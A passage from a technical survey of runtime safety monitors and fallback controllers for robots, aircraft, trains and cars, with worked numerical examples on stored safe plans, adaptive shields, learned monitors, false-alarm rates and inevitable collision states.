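2. The safe controller adds further commands to make a complete plan.
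3. The decision module checks whether this plan is *permanently safe*. The robot must stay safe while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances the model allows.
4. If the new plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
5. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module removes that command from the list unless it is the only one left.

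For example, the warehouse robot might be moving at 1 metre per second, 1.2 metres from a shelf, with time steps of half a second. The advanced controller's command is to keep going. The safe controller's plan is to keep going for one step, brake for two and then stay still. The robot would travel 1 metre under this plan and stop before the shelf, so the plan passes and the robot moves half a metre in the first step.

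The gap is now 0.7 metres. The advanced controller again commands the robot to keep going, but the new plan would again need 1 metre, so the module rejects it. The robot instead follows the stored plan, which is now to brake for two steps and stay still, and it stops 0.2 metres from the shelf. The same would have happened if the safe controller had crashed or proposed full throttle.

The safety proof shows that the robot always has a permanently safe plan, however bad both controllers are. The robot starts with such a plan, and the module replaces a plan only with another permanently safe one. After the robot executes the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the next state.

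A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. It shows that the advanced controller stays in control throughout if each of its commands leaves a permanently safe plan available, the safe controller always finds such a plan, and the module accepts every such plan.

SOTER's rule has to allow for any commands in the next two periods. This check covers only the proposed command, so it can be less conservative. However, the stored commands do not change in response to what happens. If the robot's speed stays wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the position error grows to a metre in ten seconds. Plans that soon end in a stop accumulate less error.

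The guarantee now depends on the decision module's check and the model it uses. For uncertain systems, the check is a reachability computation, and Mehmood and colleagues write that reachability methods "assume an accurate system model". They don't consider this a great burden, because proving a safe controller correct in advance also requires such a model. Their definition of a safe plan already includes disturbances, so a model with bounded disturbances is enough.

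### Seven robots and fifteen aircraft

The team first simulated robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side, and deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the safe controller once proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans. Every robot arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7.

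However, the test for the end of a plan can miss robots that will come too close to each other. Each plan ends with the robots coasting in straight lines, and the module accepts the plan if the lines ahead of them never cross. Two robots coasting towards each other on parallel lines one unit apart would pass this test but still come closer than 1.7 units. Calculating each pair's closest approach would fix this.

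The team also timed the check for seven robots with uncertainty in the model. It took about 1.5 milliseconds with errors in the measured positions and speeds, and 2 milliseconds with disturbances at every step. That is fast for a system with 28 variables, but the equations are linear, which makes the computation much easier.

In the other study, simulated F-16s fly towards one another across a circle. The safe controller consists of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers analysed it mainly for pairs of aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. With stored plans and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart.

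Stored plans can also reduce unnecessary interventions. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart by making large detours. Under the new architecture, the aircraft stayed closer to their direct routes and at least 1,600 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Under the new architecture, the aircraft flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

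This study used a model without disturbances, so simulating each plan once was enough to check it. With wind, the half-foot margin would mean little unless the check covered all possible winds. Mehmood and colleagues doubt that an existing reachability tool could handle the 240 variables that describe 15 aircraft.

Even plain simulation may be too slow. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. In the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate about seven seconds of flight for each of 15 aircraft if it simulated them one at a time. A plan has to continue until all the aircraft are moving away from each other, which may take much longer. Slow checks don't endanger the aircraft, because the aircraft keep following the stored plan, but they prevent the advanced controller from flying them.

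### Estimating where a vehicle is about to turn

A reachable set doesn't show which permitted movements are unlikely given the vehicle's recent behaviour. In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Vehicle Models Using Bayesian Estimation and Reachability Analysis*, Chou, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan give each possible movement a probability. Their monitor measures a drone's position and velocity but not its steering, so it estimates the turning rate.

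The monitor keeps a list of possible turning rates with a probability for each. Suppose there are three, left, straight and right, and they start out equally likely. If the drone's next measured position is eight times as likely under a left turn as under either of the other two, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities to 80%, 10% and 10%. Because the drone may soon change course, the monitor then averages these with the original equal probabilities before the next measurement, weighting them 70% and 30%, which gives 66%, 17% and 17%.

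Each turning rate has its own reachable set. The monitor adds the probabilities of the rates whose sets touch an obstacle, and raises an alarm if the total reaches 95%. In the example, if the sets for left and straight touch a building, the total is 90% and there is no alarm. The total is meant as an upper limit on the probability of a collision, because a set may touch an obstacle even though most of the paths in it miss.

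Computing the sets in flight would take too long, but their shape doesn't depend on where the drone is or which way it faces. The team could therefore compute 5,600 sets in advance, which took less than four hours on 25 processor cores. In flight, the monitor looks up the right sets and moves them to the drone's position. A prediction takes about a tenth of a second.

Chou and colleagues replayed 200 segments of a real drone flight and placed imaginary obstacles on the flight path or beside it. The table combines the results for straight and curved flight.

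| Look-ahead | Missed collisions | False alarms at 10 m from the path | At 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 seconds | 0% | over 99% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 seconds | 0% | 100% | 100% | over 99% | 10% |

False alarms increase because the model lets the turning rate change at every step. A drone flying at 15 metres per second and tightening its turn at the permitted rate would be about 2 metres off a straight line after two seconds, 17 after four and 45 after six. Six seconds' warning is useful in open country, but in a city a drone would almost always have a building within 50 metres. A tighter limit on how quickly the turning rate can change would reduce false alarms, if the limit is valid.

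The team compared the reachability monitor with one that simulates 100 random futures for each turning rate. The simulation monitor gave almost no false alarms but missed 96% of the collisions when it looked six seconds ahead. The reachability monitor missed none, although its 95% threshold means it could still miss some. A lower threshold would make missed collisions less likely and false alarms more common.

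### Turning a proof's assumptions into tests

A monitor can also test the model. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced ModelPlex, which uses a computer-checked safety proof to derive programs that test whether the running machine still matches the model used in the proof.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate such a test with a train that must stop before a point e. The train is at position x and moving at speed v. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and at most T seconds pass between decisions. The proof allows it to accelerate only if

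x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

As with the robot and the wall, the train must have room to accelerate until the next decision and then brake. At 20 metres per second, with A = 0.5, B = 1 and T = 1, it needs 230 metres. ModelPlex turns this condition into a *controller monitor*. If a neural network outputs a command to accelerate with 220 metres left, the monitor rejects it and the train brakes.

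The controller monitor still relies on the brakes working as modelled. According to *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016), ModelPlex also produces a *model monitor*, which checks for differences between the machine's behaviour and the model. If full braking for one second slows the train only from 20 to 19.3 metres per second, this monitor can detect that the brakes are weaker than assumed in the proof. A *prediction monitor* calculates how dangerous the current decision could be if the real motion differs from the model by a limited amount.

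Aniculaesei and colleagues applied the same idea to a simulated service robot. They modelled the robot and an oncoming obstacle as *timed automata*, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. They used a model checker to confirm passive safety, meaning that the robot never collides while it is moving. The proof assumed that obstacles move at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

While the robot drives, a monitor compares the obstacle's speed with this limit. The robot brakes if the obstacle is too fast and within a set distance, the reaction radius. When the obstacle kept to the limit, there were no collisions if the radius was large enough, but there were collisions if it was small. A large radius also let the robot avoid some obstacles that exceeded the limit, though the fastest ones still hit it before it could stop. The monitor can therefore handle obstacles only up to a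 certain speed, which increases with the reaction radius.

The team could also have made mistakes when they translated the automata into Python by hand, in which case the proof would not apply to the robot's program. They list automatic translation as future work and note that it would need verifying too.

### One proof for a whole family of models

The model monitor can detect that a train's brakes are weaker than expected. Feng and colleagues' *adaptive shield* also uses measurements to update the safety check's assumptions. Engineers prove safety once, with symbols in place of the unknown quantities, and the train fills in limits on those quantities as it runs.

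In one example, a train's acceleration under a command u is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. Full braking is the command −B. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking slows the train by at least θ_min·B − φ_max. If B is 1 metre per second squared, θ_min is 0.7 and φ_max is 0.1 metres per second squared, guaranteed braking is 0.6 metres per second squared, and stopping from 20 metres per second takes at most 333 metres. If measurements raise θ_min to 0.9 and lower φ_max to 0.05, stopping takes at most 235 metres, so the train can brake later.

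The proof must also show that tighter limits never make a safe state unsafe. Otherwise, a measurement could leave the train with no permitted action, even though the shield had classified its state as safe.

Measurements contain random errors, so the inferred limits can be wrong. The framework caps the train's total probability of failure. This cap is called the *safety budget*, and each statistical inference uses up part of it. Suppose the error in one acceleration measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. To keep the chance of a wrong limit to one in a million, the limit needs a margin of about 0.48 metres per second squared. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to about 0.048. When the budget runs out, the train keeps its current limits.

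The rules also prevent cherry-picking. A learned program must choose which measurements to combine without access to their values, and it cannot reuse a measurement in a later decision. If it could inspect 100 measurements and use only the most favourable one, its limits would be too optimistic.

Some unknowns, such as the slope of the track, vary from place to place. The shield can handle this if engineers know how quickly the slope can change, because a measurement made 100 metres back still limits what the slope can be at the current position, though less tightly. Using more measurements reduces random error, but the older ones are less relevant. Feng and colleagues let a learning program choose how many to use, because a poor choice reduces performance but not safety.

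The tests of the framework covered two train problems, a robot looking for a bridge in the dark, and an aircraft avoiding an intruder. The shielded systems never crashed in training or testing. Without a shield, the aircraft controller crashed 987 times on average during training and 25 times in testing. In the robot problem, a fixed shield could not let the robot cross because it never learned where the bridge was. Adaptive shields also earned higher scores than fixed ones in the other problems.

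The theorem guarantees that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is no greater than the safety budget. It applies only in what Feng and colleagues call *compatible* environments, those that obey the model's equations and have the assumed kind of measurement error. Their simulations met these conditions, so the absence of crashes doesn't show how often a real railway would meet them.

A constant sensor error would be particularly harmful. If every reading overstates the train's braking by 0.1 metres per second squared, the margin of 0.48 for a single reading will usually cover the error, but the margin of 0.048 for 100 readings won't. Collecting more data would shrink the margin without correcting the error, so the shield would rely on a wrong limit.

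### After an assumption has failed

Once one of a theorem's assumptions is false, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Another theorem with weaker assumptions may still provide a guarantee if it covers the robot's current state.

Engineers could prove the warehouse robot safe around walkers and, separately, around joggers. When the robot drives at 2 metres per second, the first proof requires a gap of 5 metres and the second requires 8. If someone 9 metres away starts jogging and the monitor detects it at once, the second proof guarantees that the robot can brake safely. If the person is 6 metres away, the second proof doesn't apply, and even immediate braking comes too late if the jogger keeps approaching.

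The robot could avoid this by keeping 8 metres from everyone, but then it would gain nothing from assuming that people walk. Assuming a limit on how quickly people speed up would help a little. If a walker takes a full second to reach jogging speed and the robot starts braking as soon as the person speeds up, it needs 7.25 metres instead of 8. Slow detection removes this gain, because the robot and a jogger approach each other by half a metre every tenth of a second.

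A plan with some margin can also stay safe when the model is wrong. The robot that followed its stored plan and stopped 0.2 metres from the shelf would have stopped in time even if its brakes had been a quarter weaker than modelled. The plan for the 15 aircraft had only half a foot to spare, so a small error could have led to a violation of the 1,500-foot rule. A decision module could record the margin for each plan so that engineers could see how large an error the plan can tolerate.

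An adaptive shield has a different weakness, because it can tighten its limits but not loosen them. If a train measures its brakes on dry rails and then it rains, the shield keeps the limits for dry rails. The proof treats θ as a fixed unknown, so a change in θ violates its assumptions. A model monitor could detect the weaker braking and make the train return to its original, looser limits. These would restore the guarantee only if they cover wet rails and the train still has enough distance to stop.

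Weak brakes may also go unnoticed until the train or robot needs them. Engineers can test for this by having a robot brake briefly at the start of each shift, far from any shelf, and comparing the result with the model's prediction, but they have no similar test for a person hidden behind a shelf.

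## Monitors learned from observations

Engineers can train a monitor to predict danger from what the robot can sense, without equations of motion. They run the whole system many times, record the conditions in which it fails, and train the monitor to recognize them. This is useful when a neural network steers by camera, because engineers often can't tell in advance which weather or lighting will make it fail. They also can't calculate how the network should behave, as they can calculate how quickly a robot should slow down in a brake test.

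### Learning when a controller stops working

Engineers call the conditions in which a system works safely its *operational design domain*. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, learned part of this domain for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft on the ground. A neural network estimates from wing-camera images how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a controller steers accordingly. The team treated the network as a black box and built a monitor for it in four steps:

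1. *Describe the conditions.* They wrote a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The time of day varied from 6 am to 6 pm, it rained in a third of the runs, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline.
2. *Simulate.* They ran 500 simulations in a flight simulator.
3. *Label.* The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline and stay there. A program labelled each moment as safe or unsafe by checking whether the aircraft met this requirement a little later, starting five time steps ahead. The delay makes the monitor warn in advance.
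4. *Train.* A learning program built a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions that ends in a prediction of the label.

The monitor may use only quantities the aircraft can measure reliably. The team gave it the weather, the time of day and the starting position, but not the camera images or the network's estimates, which it is supposed to check.

The first monitor raised alarms mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 pm. In those conditions, the aircraft's own shadow caused errors in the network's output, and the aircraft left the runway in most simulations. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, the monitor raised alarms much less often.

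Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet down, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. More training data of the same kind could not have fixed this, because two runs with the same weather, hour and starting position gave the monitor identical inputs, even if only one had skid marks ahead. Torfah and colleagues therefore added skid marks to the monitor's inputs and let it use the last ten time steps. The new monitor switched to the safe controller after ten steps on skid marks and switched back once the aircraft had passed them.

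The team found this problem by looking at the runs, but they also describe a way to automate the process. A program runs the system with and without the current monitor, searches for missed dangers and false alarms, and uses these counterexamples to improve the monitor. The search can find dangerous combinations of the listed conditions, but it can't add new conditions to the list.

Torfah and colleagues also penalized missed dangers more than false alarms during training. They advise against aiming for a monitor that never misses a danger, because it would usually raise so many alarms that people would ignore it.

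### Choosing among several controllers

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues give a simulated car up to 15 neural networks instead of one, because a network that fails in heavy rain may be the best one at noon. Their monitor picks a network for the current *context*. In the simpler of two driving scenarios, there are 140 contexts, each defined by one of 14 combinations of weather and time of day, whether the car is at an intersection, and one of five ranges for the distance to the car ahead. The other scenario adds the distance to the nearest pedestrian, for a total of 700. The car must not leave its lane for more than 30 simulation steps and, in the scenario with pedestrians, must not crash.

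For each controller, the monitor estimates the probability of breaking these rules with a logistic model:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = θ · ξ

Here ξ is a list of numbers describing the context, and θ is a list of weights that differs for each controller. Suppose controller A has s = −3 + 2 × rain + 1 × intersection and controller B has s = −2 + 0.5 × intersection, where "rain" and "intersection" are each 0 or 1. If the car accepts a violation probability of at most 15%, the monitor chooses as follows:

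| Context | A breaks the rules | B breaks the rules | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, straight road | 5% | 12% | A |
| Dry, intersection | 12% | 18% | A |
| Rain, straight road | 27% | 12% | B |
| Rain, intersection | 50% | 18% | Fail-safe |

In the last row, both networks exceed the limit, so the monitor switches to a fail-safe controller that drives slowly. A lower limit makes the car safer, but the monitor then uses the fail-safe controller more often.

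The model adds up the effects of separate conditions, so it can only roughly represent a hazard like the aircraft's shadow, which occurs only when the weather is clear and it is afternoon. Engineers can address this by adding "clear afternoon" as its own condition.

A *bandit algorithm* chooses the simulated runs used to fit the weights. In each round, it picks the pair of controller and context whose estimate is most uncertain, simulates it, records whether the car broke a rule, and refits the weights to all the outcomes so far. An estimate is uncertain if the controller has few runs in similar contexts. For example, after 20 runs of controller A in dry weather and none in rain, the algorithm would probably try A in rain.

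The guarantee concerns *regret*, which is how much more likely a violation is under the controller the monitor chooses than under the best available one, in the context where this difference is largest. The bound described earlier, roughly log n/√n for n training runs, shrinks slowly. Going from 1,000 runs to 100,000 reduces it only to about a sixth of its value.

The bound also includes a factor of 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the most extreme violation probability that the model allows. The factor is 2 if p is one half and about 32 if p is one in a thousand. The bound is therefore weakest for very reliable controllers, whose rare failures take many runs to measure. However, the proof covers the estimates for every controller in every context, not just the chosen one. This matters because the switch to the fail-safe depends on the estimated probability itself.

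Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested the monitors in 500 simulations per setting. When each of the 15 networks had learned to drive in only one context, a car driven by the average of their outputs broke the rules in more than half of the runs in the simpler scenario and in almost 90% in the one with pedestrians. Picking one network at a time raised the share of successful runs by about 30 percentage points, even without the fail-safe. When the team added the fail-safe and accepted a false-alarm rate of up to 30%, success reached 80% in the simpler scenario and 70% in the other.

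In contexts that none of the networks had learned, every method failed in more than half of the runs unless it used the fail-safe. When all the networks had learned all contexts, the monitor had little to exploit in the simpler scenario, and it did slightly worse than averaging until the allowed false-alarm rate reached about 10%.

These results show that choosing a controller by context can help a lot when the controllers have different weaknesses. But a car that breaks the rules in 20% or 30% of short drives is far from safe. Training the networks on more images improved every method in the scenario with pedestrians.

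The choice itself takes about 5 microseconds. The monitor generally performed worse, and lost its theoretical guarantee, when a neural network trained on the same amount of data replaced the logistic model.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

The monitor for the car uses only the current context. The monitor in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole sequence of recent observations. In one example, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles cross the runway, and the monitor receives only noisy reports of the vehicles' positions.

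A *hidden Markov model* describes such a situation with a list of possible true states, the probability of moving from each state to each other one, and the probability of each observation in each state. From a sequence of observations, a monitor can calculate how likely each state is and average the states' risks, weighted by likelihood. A state's risk is the probability of breaking the safety rule within a fixed number of steps.

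Skurka and colleagues call a monitor that does this with the true probabilities the *ideal monitor*. Even the ideal monitor can misjudge a particular landing, because its observations are incomplete. A monitor M is *cautious* if, for every possible sequence of observations τ, it reports at least as much risk as the ideal monitor M*:

M(τ) ≥ M*(τ)

The true transition probabilities are unknown, so the monitor uses a range for each one and reports the highest risk under any model within those ranges. If the true model lies within the ranges, the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk.

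Suppose a forklift is waiting beside the warehouse aisle and pulls out with a true probability of 10% per time step. The camera reports "moving" 90% of the time if the forklift has pulled out and 10% of the time if it hasn't. The risk of a collision is 60% if the forklift has pulled out and 2% if it hasn't. After one step and one report of "moving", the forklift is equally likely to have pulled out or not, so the ideal monitor reports a risk of 31%.

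Now suppose engineers have recorded 90 steps with a waiting forklift, and by bad luck it pulled out in only 5 of them. A monitor that uses this frequency reports a risk of 22%, which is too low. The method with ranges starts from a range of nearly 0 to 1, here 0.01 to 0.99, and gives it the weight of a few observations, say 10. The new limits are

(10 × 0.01 + 5) / (10 + 90) = 0.051 and (10 × 0.99 + 5) / (10 + 90) = 0.149

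The true value of 0.10 lies between them, and the monitor reports the highest risk in the range, 37%.

The ranges converge to the true probabilities as the number of recordings grows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they contain the true probabilities after any particular number. If the engineers record 900 steps and are about equally unlucky, they see 78 departures. The range is then 0.086 to 0.097, which excludes the true probability of 0.10. The effect here is small, since the monitor reports 30% instead of 31%.

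In a simulated test with two robots, a monitor that used single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor that used probability ranges hardly ever did. The difference was largest in a test with situations that almost never came up in training. The ranges stayed wide in that test, so the monitor that used them reported high risk, but the monitor with single probabilities sometimes classified very dangerous sequences as nearly safe. In one of the tests, a report took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 milliseconds with single probabilities.

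The method needs more prior knowledge than the car's monitor. Engineers must list the possible states and transitions, for example from the laws of physics, and the training runs must record the true states, which is easy in a simulator but hard in a real warehouse. When the team left out some of the variables, the convergence guarantee no longer applied, and the monitor underestimated many risks in a test based on the board game Snakes and Ladders. None of the methods came close to the ideal monitor when there were over 10,000 states.

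Engineers who have a hidden Markov model they trust can verify a learned monitor against it instead of testing the monitor on samples. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines learning with this kind of verification and notes that testing gives significantly weaker guarantees.

### Predicting when a route planner will fail

At the BARN challenge, a robot navigation competition, no team got its robot through an unknown, cluttered course without a collision. One common cause of such collisions is that the robot's route planner suddenly finds no route. Mohammad and colleagues, whose team came second, built a monitor for this failure.

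The planner draws a corridor of overlapping free regions from the robot to its goal, and then an optimizer fits a smooth path into it. The optimizer may fail when, for example, a hidden wall comes into view. Each attempt takes over a tenth of a second, so the robot can't run the optimizer at many future positions and has to predict its failures instead.

The prediction uses the number of regions in the corridor and the time until the robot would reach the edge of its current free region at its present velocity. That time is half a second if the edge is 1 metre ahead and the robot moves at 2 metres per second. Failures are more likely when the time is short or the corridor has many regions. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a value from the values at similar points, turns the two numbers into a failure probability. The team trained it on simulated drives through ten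 artificial forests.

The monitor adds up the failure probabilities over the robot's predicted future states, which gives the expected number of planning failures. In the physical experiments, the robot stopped if this number exceeded 3. It then sampled nearby points, drove to the one where the planner was most likely to succeed, and continued from there.

The sum leaves out how the failures are distributed. Thirty future states that each have a 10% chance of failure add up to 3, and so do three certain failures in a row. The second case is probably more dangerous, because a robot can often keep following its last path after a single failure. The team notes that other measures of risk would also work with their method.

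The monitor raised the planner's success rate in 120 simulated runs. It also worked on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one without any real-world training data. In both physical experiments in the paper, the robot would have crashed without the monitor. Two experiments are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the team left moving obstacles for future work. The method still relies partly on equations of motion, because a controller that predicts the robot's movement supplies the future states.

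### How many failures a monitor detects

Readers can calculate detection rates from the figures in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy, 2024). The paper's system, SALT, checks a person's request before the robot starts. If the robot would probably fail to lift a red bowl, SALT suggests a similar object the robot can lift, such as a brown bowl.

SALT's monitor is a neural network that estimates a value for each request, meant to be negative only if the robot would reach its goal without a failure on the way. The team trained the network by reachability analysis in simulation, using exact positions that a real robot would have to estimate. They compared it with a monitor that predicts the total reward, as is usual in reinforcement learning, and one that raises an alarm when five separately trained controllers disagree.

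The paper gives each outcome as a share of all trials. The table converts these figures into the share of failing trials that each monitor detected and the share of successful trials in which it raised a false alarm.

| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a narrow passage | SALT | 90% | 2% |
| | Total reward | 14% | 8% |
| | Disagreement | 9% | 16% |
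| Lifting a mug or bowl | SALT | 52% | 18% |
| | Total reward | 18% | 12% |
| | Disagreement | 84% | 49% |

The disagreement monitor's driving trials contained fewer failures (22% instead of 42%), so the comparison with it is rough. Its low detection rate is still a reason to be cautious about using disagreement as a sign of danger, since controllers that learned from the same demonstrations can all make the same mistake. SALT did much better in driving, which has 4 variables, than in lifting, which has about 20. In lifting, it missed almost half of the failures.

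### Why most alarms can be false

In SALT's driving trials, 97% of the alarms were real, partly because 42% of the trials ended in failure. A robot in regular service should fail far less often, so a much smaller share of its alarms would be real, even if the monitor were just as accurate.

Suppose there is danger in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the monitor detects 99% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe checks. In 100,000 checks:

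- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor detects 99 of them.
- 99,900 are safe, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1,998 of them.

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, about 5%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.1%.

At ten checks per second, these 100,000 checks take less than three hours and raise an alarm every five seconds on average. In a Simplex system no person has to respond to the alarms, but false ones still waste time. If each alarm switches the robot to the safe controller for two seconds and the alarms don't overlap, that controller runs the robot about 40% of the time.

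Requiring two alarms in a row may not prevent many false alarms. Successive camera images are almost identical, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one image will probably cause another in the next. If errors in successive checks were independent, the requirement would reduce false alarms to 0.04% and detection only to 98%, and about 70% of the remaining alarms would be real.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

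Learned monitors often come with a guarantee that they are *probably approximately correct*. This means that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, training produces a monitor that is wrong in at most a share ε of new cases. In the simplest version, training chooses from N possible monitors one that makes no mistakes on n independent examples. The guarantee then holds if

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

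A program choosing among a million decision trees needs about 2,100 examples to get an error of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. More flexible monitors need many more. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division of TaxiNet's conditions gives 6,144 combinations. If a monitor can give either of two answers for each combination, there are 2^6144 possible monitors, and choosing among them to the same standard takes about 427,000 examples. The examples must also be independent, so successive moments of one simulated run don't qualify.

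A monitor's error rate is an average over all cases, so it can be low even if the monitor fails in the dangerous ones. If danger occurs in 1 of 1,000 checks, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of only 0.1%. A useful guarantee must therefore limit the share of dangers that the monitor misses, and establishing that limit requires many examples of danger.

This guarantee, like those for models fitted to recordings, no longer holds when conditions change, even if only the mix of conditions changes. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of dangers in dry weather and 30% in rain. If 5% of the dangers in the training data occur in rain, its overall miss rate is about 2.5%. In a city where half of the dangers occur in rain, its miss rate is 15.5%. The same limitation applies to the conformal prediction regions that some planners draw around moving people.

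Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' bound is less sensitive to changes in how often each context occurs, because it covers the worst context instead of an average. If their logistic model is right, the bound still holds when rain becomes more common. But it covers only the contexts on their list, and none of their 14 presets includes snow.

In *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025) predict a system's future states from its past ones, without a description of the system or its controller. For example, if a robot's last three distance readings are 5.00, 4.80 and 4.58 metres, the distance fell by 20 and then 22 centimetres, so the next reading should be about 24 centimetres lower, at 4.34 metres. Their bound on the prediction error is not statistical and assumes that the system and its controller behave smoothly. A person stepping out from behind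 a shelf breaks that assumption, because the distance reading jumps.

### The simulator is a model too

Most of these monitors learned from simulators, so their training depends on a model of the environment. In Luque-Cerpa and colleagues' program for the simpler scenario, the other car starts 5 to 50 metres ahead and drives at a steady 3 to 7 metres per second. The training data therefore includes no drivers who brake hard, and the objection about exact models applies to learned monitors too.

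In one respect, a statistical guarantee requires more knowledge than a reachability guarantee. Engineers need only a valid top speed for pedestrians to compute a reachable set, but to estimate how often a monitor will fail, they also need to know how often people walk at each speed and how often they step out from behind shelves. The driving program, for example, makes all 14 combinations of weather and time equally likely, which probably isn't true of any real city.

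Engineers can avoid simulator errors by recording the robot in its real surroundings. But dangerous events are rare there, and engineers can't stage large numbers of near-collisions with real people. Torfah and colleagues mention another approach, introspective environment modelling, for surroundings that are largely unknown. The aim is to find an assumption about the surroundings that guarantees safety and that the robot can check with its own sensors. In 2021 they described the work on it as very preliminary.

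### A warning needs a working fallback

A monitor's warning helps only if the robot has a safer action to fall back on. If the monitor detects 99% of dangers and the fallback action succeeds in 80% of those cases, the robot avoids about 79% of all dangers. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% increases that share by less than one percentage point, while raising the fallback's success rate to 95% increases it by about 15 points.

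In several of these experiments, the fallback stood in for something harder to build. For TaxiNet, it was a simple program that imitated a human taking over. A real pilot needs time to notice the alarm and look at the runway, so the monitor would have to warn early enough. The simulated car's fail-safe used the simulator's built-in lane following. A real car would have to find the lane with its own sensors, perhaps in the same heavy rain that made the monitor reject the other controllers.

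The same error can also affect both the monitor and the fallback. Mohammad and colleagues use one Gaussian process to predict planning failures and to choose the point to which the robot retreats. If it underestimates the risk of planning failure at some location, the robot may get no warning there and may even retreat to it.

SALT's fallback depends on the person who made the request accepting a replacement object. Jeong and colleagues asked 20 people from robotics laboratories which replacements they would accept. With the better similarity measures, SALT's response was acceptable in 70% to 100% of cases, including those where the original request was safe. But when people wanted a red mug for drinking soup, 35% would accept neither of the two bowls. The robot arm can then do nothing, which is safe at a kitchen table but would not be for a drone in flight.

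## What safety can mean when obstacles move

Most of the fallbacks described so far end by stopping the robot. This is enough among shelves, because a stopped robot gets no closer to a shelf. But a person can walk into a stopped robot, so no controller can guarantee that they won't collide. Researchers have therefore proved weaker guarantees, which leave people and other vehicles partly responsible for avoiding collisions.

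### Which parts of the static definitions fail

For the SOTER drone, a given position and speed were either always safe or never safe. When obstacles move, the same position and speed can be safe at one moment and unsafe at another. A person 6 metres from a parked warehouse robot may be touching it four seconds later, even if the robot stays still. The safe region therefore has to depend on time or on the obstacle's position and speed. Derajić uses both approaches. Some of the methods follow the predicted paths of obstacles, and others describe each obstacle by its position relative to the robot.

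Condition P2a, which requires the safe controller to keep the robot in the safe region forever, is harder to repair. The robot in the wall example accelerates at up to a = 1 m/s² and brakes at b = 2 m/s². Suppose it is moving at 1 m/s and, instead of a wall, a person is walking towards it at V = 1.5 m/s. The robot needs half a second to stop, and in that time the gap shrinks by 1 metre. To stay out of reach, it must then speed up in reverse to 1.5 m/s, during which the gap shrinks by another 1.1 metres. After that it can keep its distance only while the aisle behind it is clear. With 20 metres of free aisle, it runs out of room in about 13 seconds.

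*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) introduced the term *inevitable collision state* for a state from which every sequence of controls the robot could apply eventually leads to a collision, though the time and the obstacle may differ between sequences. A robot must avoid all such states if it is never to collide. Suppose a car is closing in on a stopped lorry, with a cyclist alongside. If the car brakes, it still hits the lorry, and if it swerves, it hits the cyclist. Software that tests one obstacle at a time would miss this inevitable collision, because the car could avoid the lorry alone by swerving and the cyclist alone by braking.

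*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) argues that a robot can avoid inevitable collision states only if it takes into account its own dynamics and the future movement of obstacles, and looks ahead without a time limit. The last two requirements are a problem when the only information about how people will move is their top speed. In a hall measuring 20 by 30 metres, someone who walks at up to 1.5 m/s could be anywhere after 24 seconds, so no path the robot plans now is certain to stay clear for longer than that. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views*, conclude that the concept becomes ineffective here, because every state would count as an inevitable collision state.

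This overstates the danger somewhat, because the robot will see where the person actually goes. In an open hall, a much faster robot that keeps watching a single pursuer can stay out of reach. But proofs of this kind need strong assumptions, such as a robot whose top speed is a multiple of everyone else's. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* also concludes that permanent safety among moving obstacles is impossible in general, and achieves it only in two special cases.

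### Passive safety

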